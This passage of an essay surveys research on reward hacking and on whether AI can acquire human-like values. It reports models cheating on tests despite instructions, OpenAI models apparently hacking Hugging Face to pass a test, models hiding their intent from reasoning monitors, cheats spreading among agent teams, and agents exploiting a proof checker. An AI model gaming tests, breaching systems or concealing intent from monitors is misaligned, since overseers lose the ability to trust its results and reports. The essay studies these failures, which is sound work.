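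Telling a model not to cheat may not help much. Rogero reports a 2025 test by METR, which evaluates AI models, in which a model cheated in 80% of attempts. It still cheated in 70% when METR told it not to reward hack, and in 95% when METR told it to use only methods the task's designer would have intended.

In a comment on his reply to Silver and Sutton, Byrnes predicted that companies would very soon correct this sort of dishonesty in models such as OpenAI's o3, without new ideas. This now looks too optimistic. In June 2026, METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested on the same software tasks. The following month, OpenAI models hacked the AI company Hugging Face, apparently to cheat on a test. But studies have reached different conclusions about whether more capable models generally cheat more, and models from different companies behave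 very differently.

Research on monitoring supports Byrnes's point about lying. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and another AI can read it for signs of cheating. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues found that when they used such a monitor to set rewards, models under strong training pressure kept cheating but wrote reasoning that hid their intent.

In another method, called inoculation prompting, developers tell a model during training that cheating is allowed. The model can still earn rewards by cheating, but doing so no longer means disobeying instructions. Anthropic found that models that learned to cheat this way were less likely to behave badly in other situations. The same reward can have different effects depending on how the model interprets what people want.

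Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested how agents influence one another in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents were given programming problems with a test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade cheating, but agents could report the test or submit correct code that failed it. In one experiment, 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams that shared a record of everyone's work, 94% of agents who saw that the test had accepted a teammate's cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

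Rejecting cheats did not fully prevent them from spreading. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing one in the record. The agents may have learned from a teammate's cheat how to pass an otherwise impossible test. They may also have taken the cheat's acceptance as permission. In another experiment, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated after Vaid told them only that the system accepted code that passed the visible tests.

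Claude Opus 5.5 behaved differently, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. The experiments used only programming problems, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them.

*Steve Byrnes's Shortform* defines reward hacking more strictly, as getting a high reward during training in a way the designers did not want. Vaid's agents were no longer being trained, so by this definition they were cheating but not reward hacking. Their behaviour shows that a model can pass an honesty test when working alone and fail when working with others, which makes the results of training harder to check. It does not show which training rewards made the agents willing to cheat.

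Even checks on mathematical proofs can be unreliable. According to the technology site tbreak, researchers at Google DeepMind asked 100 agents to work on 71 mathematical conjectures. One agent found a flaw in a simplified proof checker, and fake solutions spread to all the remaining problems within 27 minutes. Some other agents discovered the fakes and complained without human prompting.

### Skill and values

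Many abilities do not seem to require human rewards. *Reward is enough* (2021) argues that different rewards in different environments can produce different forms of intelligence, such as echolocation in bats and tool use in chimpanzees. Silver and Sutton add that even one simple goal may lead an AI to learn many skills if its environment is complex enough. AlphaProof, one of their examples, became good at mathematics without hunger or a need for friendship. It began with about 100,000 formal proofs, then learned from 100 million more that it generated by working with a computer proof system.

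This is strong evidence for subjects where computers can check answers. But AlphaProof began with human proofs and needed an enormous amount of practice, so it does not show that a simple reward could let a machine learn as efficiently as a child.

Physical skills may depend more on inherited knowledge. Byrnes notes that a person can learn to drive in about a week, while teaching AI to drive took dozens of experts 15 years and about $5 billion. One commenter replied that new drivers have spent years watching traffic, and that people have redesigned cars and roads for more than a century to suit human abilities. Another added that evolution had already prepared people's vision and movement, and doubted that better rewards explained most of the difference.

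The commenters make a good case that driving is an unfair comparison. A newborn zebra has had no practice on land and has no roads designed for it, so it is better evidence that inherited content can save a learner time. But this content could be ready-made circuits for movement rather than knowledge about objects. Engineers might also replace it by training one robot in simulation and copying the result into every new robot.

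Pretraining can substitute for some social instincts. Byrnes explains that people copy others only when they want to. Someone may take up skateboarding because a person they admire does it, or avoid it because a person they despise does. A language model doesn't need this motive, because learning to predict what people write also teaches it to write like them. It can pick up habits of kindness and cooperation without the instincts that produced them in people.

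Byrnes considers this a real reason to trust the apparent kindness of language models, but not of future agents that learn mainly from rewards. Language models are already moving towards this kind of learning. Rogero cites evidence that models with more reinforcement learning after pretraining cheat more often, although Claude Opus 5.5's behaviour in Vaid's experiments suggests that this is avoidable.

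Engineers probably don't need to copy any of the three human inheritances closely to build an AI that can write, program or prove theorems. Pretraining provides most of the initial knowledge, and fairly simple rewards can improve skills whose results a computer can check. A robot that learns from as little experience as a child does may need innate knowledge, better rewards or a better timetable, but current evidence does not show which matters most.

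Human-like concern for others is probably harder to rebuild than knowledge or a developmental timetable. Engineers can check an AI's knowledge against the world and judge a timetable by the test scores of the AI trained on it, but they have no comparably reliable test of whether an AI cares about people when nobody is watching. Today's language models may acquire enough of this concern by imitating people. An AI that learned mainly from its own experience would need rewards that produced this concern, and nobody yet knows how to write them.
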